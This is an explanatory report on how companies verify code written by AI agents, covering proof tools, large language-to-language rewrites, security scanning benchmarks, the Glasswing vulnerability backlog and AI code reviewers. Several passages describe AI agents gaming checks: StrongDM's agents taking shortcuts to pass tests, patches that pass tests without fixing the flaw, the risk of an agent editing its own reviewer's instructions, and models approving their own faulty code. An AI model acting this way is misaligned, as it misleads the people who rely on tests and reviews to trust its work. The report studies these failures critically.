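Proof is most attractive for systems that run many operations at once, where tests are weakest because a bug may appear only when the operations happen in an unlucky order. Amazon Web Services (AWS) compares the problem to shuffling a deck of 52 cards, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. On 30 November 2026 it announced Project Code Confidence, or C2, which combines language models with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS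 accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, C2 first reads a program and its documentation to work out what the program is meant to do, then tries to prove that the code does this in every case. When it finds an apparent bug, C2 generates an ordinary test to confirm it, rates its severity and suggests a fix.

AWS tried C2 on 22 popular open-source projects. C2 found nine flaws in a widely used Rust tool for measuring program performance, and several ways a well-known database could lose data. In a storage system that some payment services use, it found a fault that could have charged customers twice. This last find is especially impressive because ordinary tests could easily have missed the fault. But C2's catch rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many faults the projects contained. C2 also has to infer the intended behavior from the code and its documentation,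 so it could repeat the misreading that produced a bug. AWS is offering C2 in early access and plans to use it on its own databases and storage.

### Rewrites, where the old program supplies the answers

Independent answers are easy to find when a company already has a working program. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a post in which a developer described using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript code, from C++ into Rust. The standard was unusually strict, since the new version had to produce exactly the same output as the old one, byte for byte. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The agents produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and the developer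 reported that nothing that used to work had stopped working.

Sumner's rewrite of Bun was about 40 times as large. In 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and the final change added just over a million lines. The agents had to satisfy tests from before the rewrite, because Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the change once the suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted. Other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, and Sumner read much of it himself beside the original.

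The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old code added a file to a list inside a check that ran in every version of the program. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development sometimes broke for users, though it worked in the debugging version.

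Another regression was easier to see by reading the code. An agent had set a storage limit to 64, where the original used 2,048, and left a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A million checks missed the mistake, but anyone who had read the comment would have known to question the limit. The lower limit also exposed an older bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Copying existing bugs is a risk whenever the old program is the standard for the new one.

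Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a good result, though the count covers only those found by early July, before the finished version's general release. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models for much of the work. Some evidence from outside Bun's own tests comes from Claude Code, which has run on the new version since June. He writes that hardly anyone noticed the change, apart from a faster start on Linux. He also lists 128 bugs in the previous release that the new version fixes.

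GitHub took smaller steps when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. The rewrite produced 800,000 lines of production Rust, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the move from TypeScript took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, with new Rust parts working alongside the remaining TypeScript. Users could therefore run into problems a piece at a time, whereas Bun's users got the whole rewrite at once.

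GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 pull requests contained all of the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, more than 20 times the mean change at the company that He et al. studied. Human reviewers can check the design and riskiest parts of a change that size, but probably not every line.

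Comparison with an older version can also help with ordinary changes, which are meant to alter what the program does. In the shop's original repair, an engineer could run the old and new delivery rules on every total from €0.00 to €200.00. The results should differ only at €50.00. Any other difference would mean that the agent had changed something nobody asked for. A reviewer can check a list of differences much faster than the code behind it. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so someone has to decide what the right answers are.

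### Teams that stopped requiring human review

StrongDM's AI team, which three people founded in July 2025, has gone furthest. Its rules forbid humans to write or review code. After agents learned to pass its ordinary tests by taking shortcuts, the team turned to what it calls scenarios. Each scenario describes a user's task from beginning to end, and the team often stores it outside the codebase so that the agent can't tailor its code to it. A language model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of observed attempts at the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

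StrongDM runs the scenarios against copies of services its products connect to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Agents built the copies to imitate the real services' behavior, even in unusual cases. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

McCarthy's account explains this method in detail but gives almost no results. It includes no satisfaction scores, no count of faults that reached customers and no comparison with human-reviewed code. Its most specific number is a target of spending at least $1,000 a day on AI per engineer. The satisfaction score also counts all failures equally, which matters particularly for this company because it builds security software. If 980 of 1,000 attempts are satisfactory, the score is 98% whether the other 20 show a date in the wrong format or let a former employee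 log in. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes the related objection that a team building such software has come to treat human review as an obstacle.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI used Codex to write both the code and the tests for a product of about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, built it in five months, merging roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team allows human review but doesn't require it. Before merging a change, Codex reviews it, has other agents review it, and revises it until they approve. Codex often merges the change itself. It can also start the product, click through it, and record video of it before and after fixing a bug. This video is stronger evidence than a test the same agent wrote, because an engineer can watch it and see whether the product does the right thing.

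Few checks can block a merge in this project. When a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of stopping work. Lopopolo argues that agents can correct mistakes with little effort, while waiting for people holds up a lot of work. He adds that this would be irresponsible in a project that produced code more slowly.

Lopopolo gives output figures and estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but he gives no defect rate or count of failures. He also reports that agents copied poor patterns already in the codebase, and that engineers were spending every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and submit fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. He says the team doesn't yet know how coherent such a codebase will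 remain over several years.

The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and a few outside testers. If it broke, colleagues complained and an agent fixed it. The argument that mistakes do little harm doesn't apply to a shop that has charged its customers twice. Osmani (2026) makes much the same point in *Agentic Code Quality*. He notes that software executive Guillermo Rauch's list of situations in which developers may skip reading the code includes only low-stakes work, such as prototypes and programs with no users. Osmani still reads code, but is willing to let strict automatic checks replace reading in places he has chosen deliberately. This is one engineer's judgment, and he offers no data for it.

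Leaving part of the code unread was much easier to justify for Bun's rewrite than it is for StrongDM's products. Bun had a great many tests that came from outside the rewrite, and Sumner made sure they all ran. He still read a large part of the code.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject a change even if it passes every test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that compares AI models on whether maintainers would accept their changes. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. Each task gives an agent a real codebase and a problem to solve. The grading combines the maintainers' criteria with tests that the agent can't see. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes these criteria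 as including whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the requirements stricter. More than 20 developers took part, each spending over 40 hours on a task. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the remaining criteria contribute to a weighted score. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and no other model in the comparison reached 30%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November.

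Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of its attempts must have met all of the blocking criteria. If those attempts averaged 90% on the weighted score, about half of all attempts met the criteria, and the rest each had at least one fault serious enough to block the change. The score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that nobody stated but a competent engineer would infer. For example, the instructions might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. An agent that fixes only the first has followed its instructions, and a test written from those instructions would pass. In the online shop example, the colleague checks for this kind of gap by asking whether the mobile app has the same delivery bug. Cognition's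 graders also expect agents to reuse the project's existing code and to write tests that catch real faults.

Microsoft's reviewers often suggested improvements to code that already worked. Tests are least able to replace this part of review, because they don't produce such suggestions. Architecture rules like Lopopolo's can enforce some of these improvements once somebody has noticed the pattern and written it down.

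FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the one maintainers apply. Cognition based its tasks on changes that projects had already merged, then audited those changes closely. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differed from the merged one, often because the audit had found subtle edge cases. One of its auditing agents found a security hole in code that a project was already using. An agent could therefore fall short of FrontierCode's criteria and still write code as good as much of what human reviewers approve.

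## Checking agent-written code for security flaws

Tests mostly check what software does when people use it as intended. Attackers look for other ways to use it, so code can pass every test and still let a stranger read customers' addresses. A fault that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability, and finding one usually takes separate checks.

### Four kinds of flaw

Input checks stop data from acting as instructions. Suppose an agent writes the online shop's search box so that it puts a customer's text directly into a database command. Someone who types part of a command instead of a product name can make the database return the whole customer list. Engineers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language most databases use. In a similar attack, called cross-site scripting, a customer hides a small program in a product review, and it runs in the browser of everyone who opens the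 page.

Permission checks confirm that a person is allowed to see or change something. If a customer's order appears at a web address ending in 1041, changing the number to 1042 shouldn't bring up somebody else's order. Without the check, the page still works for everyone who looks only at their own orders, so ordinary tests pass. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026), a public list of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code, includes one such case in a program called MyTube, where people who had not logged in could become administrators by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password.

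An agent can also expose secrets. To connect the shop to its payment provider, it might write the provider's secret key directly into a file, where anyone who can read the codebase can copy it. Deleting the line later leaves the key in Git's history, so the company has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

Most programs also depend on packages, which are code that other people publish for anyone to download. A language model can invent a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. At first the installation fails and does no harm. But if an attacker guesses which names models tend to invent and publishes a malicious package under one of them, the next agent that tries to install a package by that name will get the malicious one. Attackers also use misspellings of popular names, which can fool people as well as agents.

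### What the 45% figure measures

The most widely quoted figure on this subject, that 45% of AI-generated code is insecure, is based on a much narrower finding. It comes from a July report by Veracode (2025), a company that sells tools for finding security flaws.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, a model writes a function from a comment describing it. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography (protecting data with a method that attackers can break) and log injection, in which an attacker slips false entries into a program's record of events. Veracode chose functions that a programmer could write either safely or unsafely. It didn't ask the models for secure code, and it graded the results with its own scanner.

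The 45% is therefore the share of these tasks in which the models wrote a flaw. It isn't the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, although Veracode has sometimes described it that way. In much of a real product's code, such as the shop's delivery rule, none of the four mistakes is possible.

Newer models do somewhat better. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56% in July 2026, and Veracode (2026) reported 62% in October. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) examines the October results for 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, and the weakest models scored between 44% and 50%.

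Veracode called the 73% a record, well above a previous high of 68%. But in November 2025 it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on the same 80-task benchmark. If the October test also had 80 tasks, each was worth 1.25 percentage points, so the best score had risen by about one task in a year.

The improvement in the average was uneven too. In July, models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of the SQL injection tasks, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting and 12% of those on log injection. By October the first two rates had barely changed and cross-site scripting had reached only 18%, so most of the gain must have come from log injection. Veracode's explanation is that a model can avoid SQL injection by following a standard pattern, but to prevent cross-site scripting it must trace a customer's text through the program to the page where it appears. A model that sees only one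 function may also be unable to tell whether another part of the program already makes the text safe.

Veracode's published rates are slightly inconsistent. The four kinds of flaw have equal numbers of tasks, so the overall rate should be the average of the four. For July that average is 49%, but Veracode reported 56%. It may have calculated the figures from different sets of models. Until Veracode explains the difference, a change of a few points between its reports is hard to interpret.

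A bigger gap is that Veracode's updates have no human baseline. They compare models with one another, so they can't show whether an agent's code is less secure than code by the engineers who used to write it. Veracode notes that tracing data through a program is difficult even for humans. The scanner also graded the code before anyone had reviewed it, so the pass rate measures the code entering a company's checks rather than the code that reaches customers. Any false alarms from the scanner lower the models' pass rates, and Veracode benefits commercially when the results look bad.

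### Counts from real projects

CodeRabbit, the AI-review vendor that sponsored the LeadDev survey, published its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* in December 2025. The report compares 320 open-source pull requests co-authored by AI with 150 apparently written by people alone. The AI changes averaged 10.83 issues each and the human ones 6.45, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. These averages are the source of the claim that AI code has 1.7 times as many issues. The issues include logic errors, slow code and code that is hard to maintain, so the ratio does not measure security flaws specifically.

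The people and the AI in this comparison did different tasks. CodeRabbit also counted issues per change, which makes longer changes look worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change grew about 1.7-fold as agents took over. If AI changes in CodeRabbit's sample were longer than human ones by the same factor, length alone could explain the difference.

The study may have understated the difference between AI and human code, because AI may have helped with some of the supposedly human changes. David Loker of CodeRabbit acknowledged that authorship was difficult to check. CodeRabbit also devised the issue categories itself. An issue in a pull request may never reach users, because the project's reviewers may catch it before the merge.

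Published vulnerabilities are a stricter measure because each one got past whatever checks the project had. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* (2026) describes how researchers start from a vulnerability's fix and use Git's history to find the edit that introduced it. They then check that edit for an AI coding tool's signature and use language models to assess whether the edit caused the problem. By 24 March 2026, they had scanned 46,831 advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) and traced 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, more than half of them of high or critical severity.

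Seventy-eight out of 46,831 is less than 0.2%, but that share is weak evidence of how safe AI-written code is. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix to start from, and many agent-written edits have no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, 2026) that the count is a lower bound. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent program that appears to be largely AI-written. It has more than 300 advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI's part in only about 20.

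Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that monthly cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The count may have risen because agents were writing more code, because more people were searching for flaws, or because the code had become less secure. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much agent-written and human-written code was in use.

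None of these analyses gave people and current models the same tasks, so they don't show whether agents write less secure code than people do. They do show that even the best models still make well-known mistakes when nobody asks for secure code. Asking takes little effort, and a company can put its security rules in the standing instructions its agents read, but it still needs to check the code.

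### What each check can find

The easiest check to run is a secret scan, which searches each change for text that looks like a password or key. It is best run before the change leaves the engineer's machine, because a key that reaches the shared codebase needs replacing. Many services give their keys a recognizable format, which the scanner finds easily. It may miss an ordinary word used as a password, and it can't find a secret that the program assembles or prints only when it runs.

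A dependency scan compares the packages in a change with public lists of vulnerable and malicious ones. It can't recognize a malicious package that nobody has reported yet, such as one an attacker publishes under an invented name. The scan may also come too late, because some packages run code as soon as they are installed, and an agent may install one while working, before it submits anything for scanning. A company can reduce this risk by letting agents install only from an internal collection of approved packages, and by requiring a person to approve additions. Recording the exact version and a digital fingerprint of each package prevents a later substitution.

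Static analysis examines code without running it. The scanner follows data from where it enters a program, such as the shop's search box, to where it could do harm, such as a database command, and reports any path without a safety check. It can find SQL injection, cross-site scripting and log injection this way, and can also recognize outdated cryptography. It can lose track of data that passes through code it can't read, and it raises false alarms when it doesn't recognize a safety check. It is poor at finding missing permission checks, because code that fetches order 1042 looks the same whether or not the person asking is allowed to see the order, and the scanner has no information about the shop's rules.

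An AI security pass can sometimes infer those rules. If every other page checks who owns an order and one doesn't, a language model may detect the missing check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* describes one such product, which traces data across files and gives a confidence rating, severity and steps to reproduce for each finding. It also suggests a patch. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, a person must approve every patch before anyone can apply it.

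As with AWS's C2, nobody knows how much an AI pass misses. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, they concentrated on memory faults, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. These faults are the easiest to confirm because tools can detect them when the program runs. The total is therefore little evidence of how well Claude finds missing permission checks. It does find some, and Anthropic (2026) lists one in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass login completely and gain administrator rights.

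For login, payment and permission code, a named expert should also read the change. The expert can ask questions whose answers may not be written down, such as whether shop assistants may refund orders they placed themselves. The expert should be named because members of a security team can each assume that a colleague has looked. The expert's answers can also become tests. For example, a test could log in as one customer, request another customer's order and check that the request is refused. Experts have limited time and can overlook things, so the automatic checks should catch the simpler flaws first.

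A company can test its whole review process by borrowing from mutation testing: it plants security flaws and records which step catches each one. The flaws might include a fake payment key, an unsafe search box, an unapproved package and an order page with no ownership check. The company should vary them over time and include some that resemble its own past vulnerabilities. A secret scanner that catches every fake key may make a security report look impressive, but it won't detect the missing ownership check.

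### Finding flaws without fixing them

AI has made vulnerabilities much faster to find, and repairs haven't kept up. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and records its findings in a public ledger. Much of this code is older than coding agents, but any company that scans its code heavily can end up with a similar backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities.

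The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data. The ledger listed 217 flaws that maintainers had fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to them. The remaining entries were duplicates, findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, and 193 flaws that it had not yet reported.

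Anthropic's summary counts 629 flaws as fixed, about 12% of those reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied, and that only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
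| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The first delay comes before maintainers hear anything, because a security firm has to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is and write a report. The firms had done this for about one finding in six. Anthropic says this human review limits how quickly flaws are reported, and that some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

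Between early September and early November, Claude found possible flaws more than 50 times as fast as maintainers fixed them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic added 11,813 findings in that period, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. That comparison is too harsh. On Anthropic's broader measure, fixes rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) to 629. Many maintainers had also had little time to respond, because more than half of the reports had appeared in the ledger since September.

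Anthropic now sends some findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, which avoids the wait for human review but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count as published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but that rate covers only findings that the outside firms had checked. It also includes known bugs and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

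Better reports would not remove the bottleneck. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, describes receiving 372 reports in one email at 1 a.m. They were well written, included steps for reproducing each fault, and contained no false positives that he could find. But he maintains radare2's more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and the project's policy is to fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

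Claude's severity ratings have been a poor guide to which security flaws to fix first. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, the top two categories, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A company that uses an AI scanner should have its own engineers rate a sample of the findings before it relies on the scanner's ratings to set priorities.

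Paid engineers make a large difference to how many flaws get fixed. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company taking part in Glasswing, included more than five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla put 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found into a single version of Firefox. Pancake describes this as roughly two months of work for more than 100 developers. A company that doubles its scanning without freeing engineers for repairs will mostly get a longer list of unfixed flaws.

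Agents can write the repairs too, but these need careful checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and how the models worked, in some cases providing a tool that checked each attempt. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. This is a better standard than a scanner's result because it depends on whether an attack still works. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked one way to exploit a flaw but left another open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

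Six difficult cases can't give a failure rate for ordinary flaws, and both companies have since released newer models. The failures are still a good guide to what a reviewer should check. An agent could make the shop's search box reject only the exact text from the scanner's report. A test using that text would then pass, but an attacker would only need to type something slightly different. The reviewer should try variations of the attack, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and confirm that customers can still search for a name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe also has a meaning in SQL. The company can then record the flaw as fixed when the repair reaches production and track how many days that took.

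## Using AI reviewers on agent-written code

A company without enough people to review its code changes can have a language model review them. These AI reviewers comment on proposed changes, and some can also approve or block them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 93% had seen a review bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. An AI reviewer makes up for lost human review only if it finds faults that people would have missed and doesn't lead them to read less carefully.

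### From a change to a comment

According to Anthropic's documentation, its Code Review product for GitHub can review a pull request when someone opens it, after every later edit, or on request. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault. Their first findings include many mistakes, so a second pass checks each one against what the code does. For example, an agent might report that an online shop's delivery function charges €4.90 for an empty basket. The second pass would drop that finding if the checkout page never calls the function when the basket is empty.

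The product then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. It labels a finding "Important" if it is a bug worth fixing before the merge, "Nit" if it is a minor point, and "Pre-existing" if the bug was there before the change. A review takes 20 minutes on average. It usually costs $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied averaged 44 changes a month. At that rate, one review per change would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer per month, and reviewing again after every edit would cost more.

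By default, the product looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can adjust the review with a file of instructions. The file might limit the number of nits, or require the reviewer to cite a specific line for any claim about how code behaves instead of guessing from a function's name.

The reviewer also needs to know what the change was for. In an example from an Anthropic course, an insurer's website fetches the status of a claim every time it redraws part of a page. The code works, but the written plan requires the site to store the status, because an older system behind the site can handle only 50 requests a second. A reviewer without the plan would have no reason to object.

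### Permission to block or approve

Code Review always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so by default it can't block a merge. A company that wants it to block merges must write its own rule, for example to stop any change with an "Important" finding. The rule also has to cover changes that didn't get a complete review. A review that crashes or times out gets the same neutral result, and the product skips reviews once the company reaches its spending limit. If the rule checks only for reported bugs, it will let those changes through.

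*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes the stricter policy that the team applies to its own work. Several agents vote on each finding, and any open finding blocks the merge. A separate security review can also block it.

In November 2026 Anthropic combined Code Review with two newer agents under the name Claude Ship. One, PR Steward, responds to review comments, repairs failing tests and resolves conflicts with other people's changes, but leaves approval and merging to the team. The other can approve routine changes under a written policy, which also lists the code that a person must always approve. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends starting this second agent in "observe mode", where it posts its decisions without approving anything, until they match those of the company's human reviewers. Agreement is a limited test, because the agent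 and the reviewers could be approving the same faulty changes.

Developers can try much of this with one command, `/ship`. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings it judges valid and watches the request for up to seven days. It won't commit edits to the files that hold the reviewer's instructions, which is sensible because an agent that could edit those files could weaken its own review.

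Lopopolo's team at OpenAI gave agents more freedom, often letting Codex merge changes itself. OpenAI has also released a tool that adds review by a second model to coding assistants, according to Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

When one agent fixes whatever another finds, the two can go on for many rounds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. More rounds don't necessarily find more faults. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round in the same session produced 62% more false alarms without catching a larger share of the faults.

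### Anthropic's test on past incidents

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached production. These bugs were a demanding test because they had all got past the checks Anthropic had at the time.

The essay gives no false alarm rate, so readers can't tell what share of the reviewer's warnings would be real. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 changes contain a bug that would cause an incident, and the reviewer catches 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 970 changes, about half of its warnings are real. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, it raises 97 false alarms, and only about one warning in 11 is real. Engineers might then start dismissing warnings, including some of the 10 that matter. The claim that review "would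 have caught" a bug assumes that someone would have acted on the warning.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many incidents it examined or how it chose them. The result would look better if the sample left out failures that are hard to see in code, such as those that appear only under heavy traffic. The reviewer may also have been tuned on the same incidents that were in the retrospective. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it raises the score. If the incidents did overlap, the reviewer would probably catch fewer than a third of new bugs. A company repeating the exercise could avoid this problem by tuning its reviewer on older incidents and testing it on newer ones.

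The essay gives no details about the two thirds of bugs that the review would have missed. Some may have been impossible to find by reading the change. A better reviewer would not help with those, and the company would need to rely on staged release. Others may have been visible in the change. To sort its own missed bugs into these two groups, a company can ask an engineer who knows the cause of each bug to reread the original change.

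The Claude Code team's later figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of AI review. Wang reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. The team also relies on tests, staged release and human approval, and the models writing the code may have improved over the summer.

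### Catch rates and false alarms in other tests

Kumar (2026) found much lower performance in *SWE-PRBench*, which compared AI reviewers with people. The study gave eight models 350 pull requests from active open-source projects, and a language model judged whether their comments matched those of the human reviewers. When the models saw only the changed lines, they raised between 15% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. This range doesn't measure the share of bugs caught, because human reviewers often comment on other things (at Microsoft, only about one comment in seven concerned a defect) and a model gets no credit for finding a bug that they missed.

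More surprisingly, all eight models did worse when Kumar gave them the full files, and worse still with related code from elsewhere in the project. Products like Code Review depend on reading that surrounding code. But the models Kumar tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and the commercial products split the reading among several agents, so they may not have this problem. A company can check by running its reviewer with and without the surrounding code on changes with known faults.

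Tests of commercial reviewers give higher figures. *Agentic Code Review* reports that CodeRabbit came first in an independent benchmark by Martian in early 2026, with about 49% of its comments judged correct. In another benchmark, CodeRabbit caught 44% of bugs and its competitor Greptile caught about 82%, but Greptile raised more false alarms. A reviewer can usually catch more bugs by commenting more, so neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate is very informative without the other.

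AI reviewers also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often judged correct code as failing its requirements. Rewording the instructions reduced one kind of error, either rejecting correct code or accepting faulty code, but increased the other.

An agent that acts on a false alarm can break working code. Imbue (2026) ran its AI reviewer, Vet, on 15 solutions that already passed all their tests. Vet raised issues in eight of them. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two were real problems or possible edge cases. When agents addressed the findings, one solution broke because the agent changed more than the finding required. One failure in 15 is too few to give a reliable rate, but it is a good reason to rerun every test after a fix prompted by a review.

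Developers' responses are another way to judge an AI reviewer, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic reported that its engineers marked under 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. In the product, users can mark a finding as wrong by clicking an optional thumbs-down button. If Anthropic collected its figure this way, it would not count wrong findings that engineers ignored. By contrast, paddo had every finding from a second reviewer checked against the code, and about one in four was wrong.

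Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool (InfoQ, 2026). The 54% includes comments by the AI reviewer, so it isn't comparable to the roughly 21% of changes that drew a written human comment at He et al.'s company. A reviewer that comments on many changes will raise this number whether or not its comments are useful.

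Some researchers count how often developers adopt a reviewer's exact edit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) collected 88,011 suggested edits from AI agents and 25,673 from people on GitHub. Agents suggested edits in 56.6% of their review conversations, and people did so in 20.8% of theirs. Counting adopted edits misses cases where developers agreed with a comment but wrote their own fix. It also includes unnecessary edits that someone accepted to end the discussion. A company will learn more by having an engineer review a sample of comments each month and record whether each was right and whether it led to a code change.

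### When the same model writes and reviews

Nearly half of the organisations in the LeadDev survey had agents review their own code. The obvious risk is that an agent could repeat its mistakes in review, for example by misreading the shop's delivery rule the same way it did when writing the code.

How often a model approves its own errors depends heavily on the model. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined models' rewrites of old code into a more modern form and found 262 that behaved differently from the original. When the same models reviewed these rewrites, they approved 83 of them (31.7%). Five models caught essentially all of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100% of theirs. The model that made errors most often, in 65% of its rewrites, caught them all in review, while another made errors in 42% and approved every one. A company therefore can't infer how well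 a model will review its own code from how well it writes code.

Models can also recognise many security flaws that they introduced. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that an automated logic tool had proved vulnerable, and asked the model that wrote each piece to review it for security. The models identified 70 of the 89. This is strong evidence against a complete blind spot, and a reason to have a model review code even if it wrote that code. But all 89 pieces were vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

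Seeing the conversation that produced the code may also affect an AI reviewer's judgment. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate code more favorably when it is presented as their own, especially within the same conversation. A common remedy is to have a model review the code in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation. The Claude Code team has a second agent review code this way before anyone opens a pull request.

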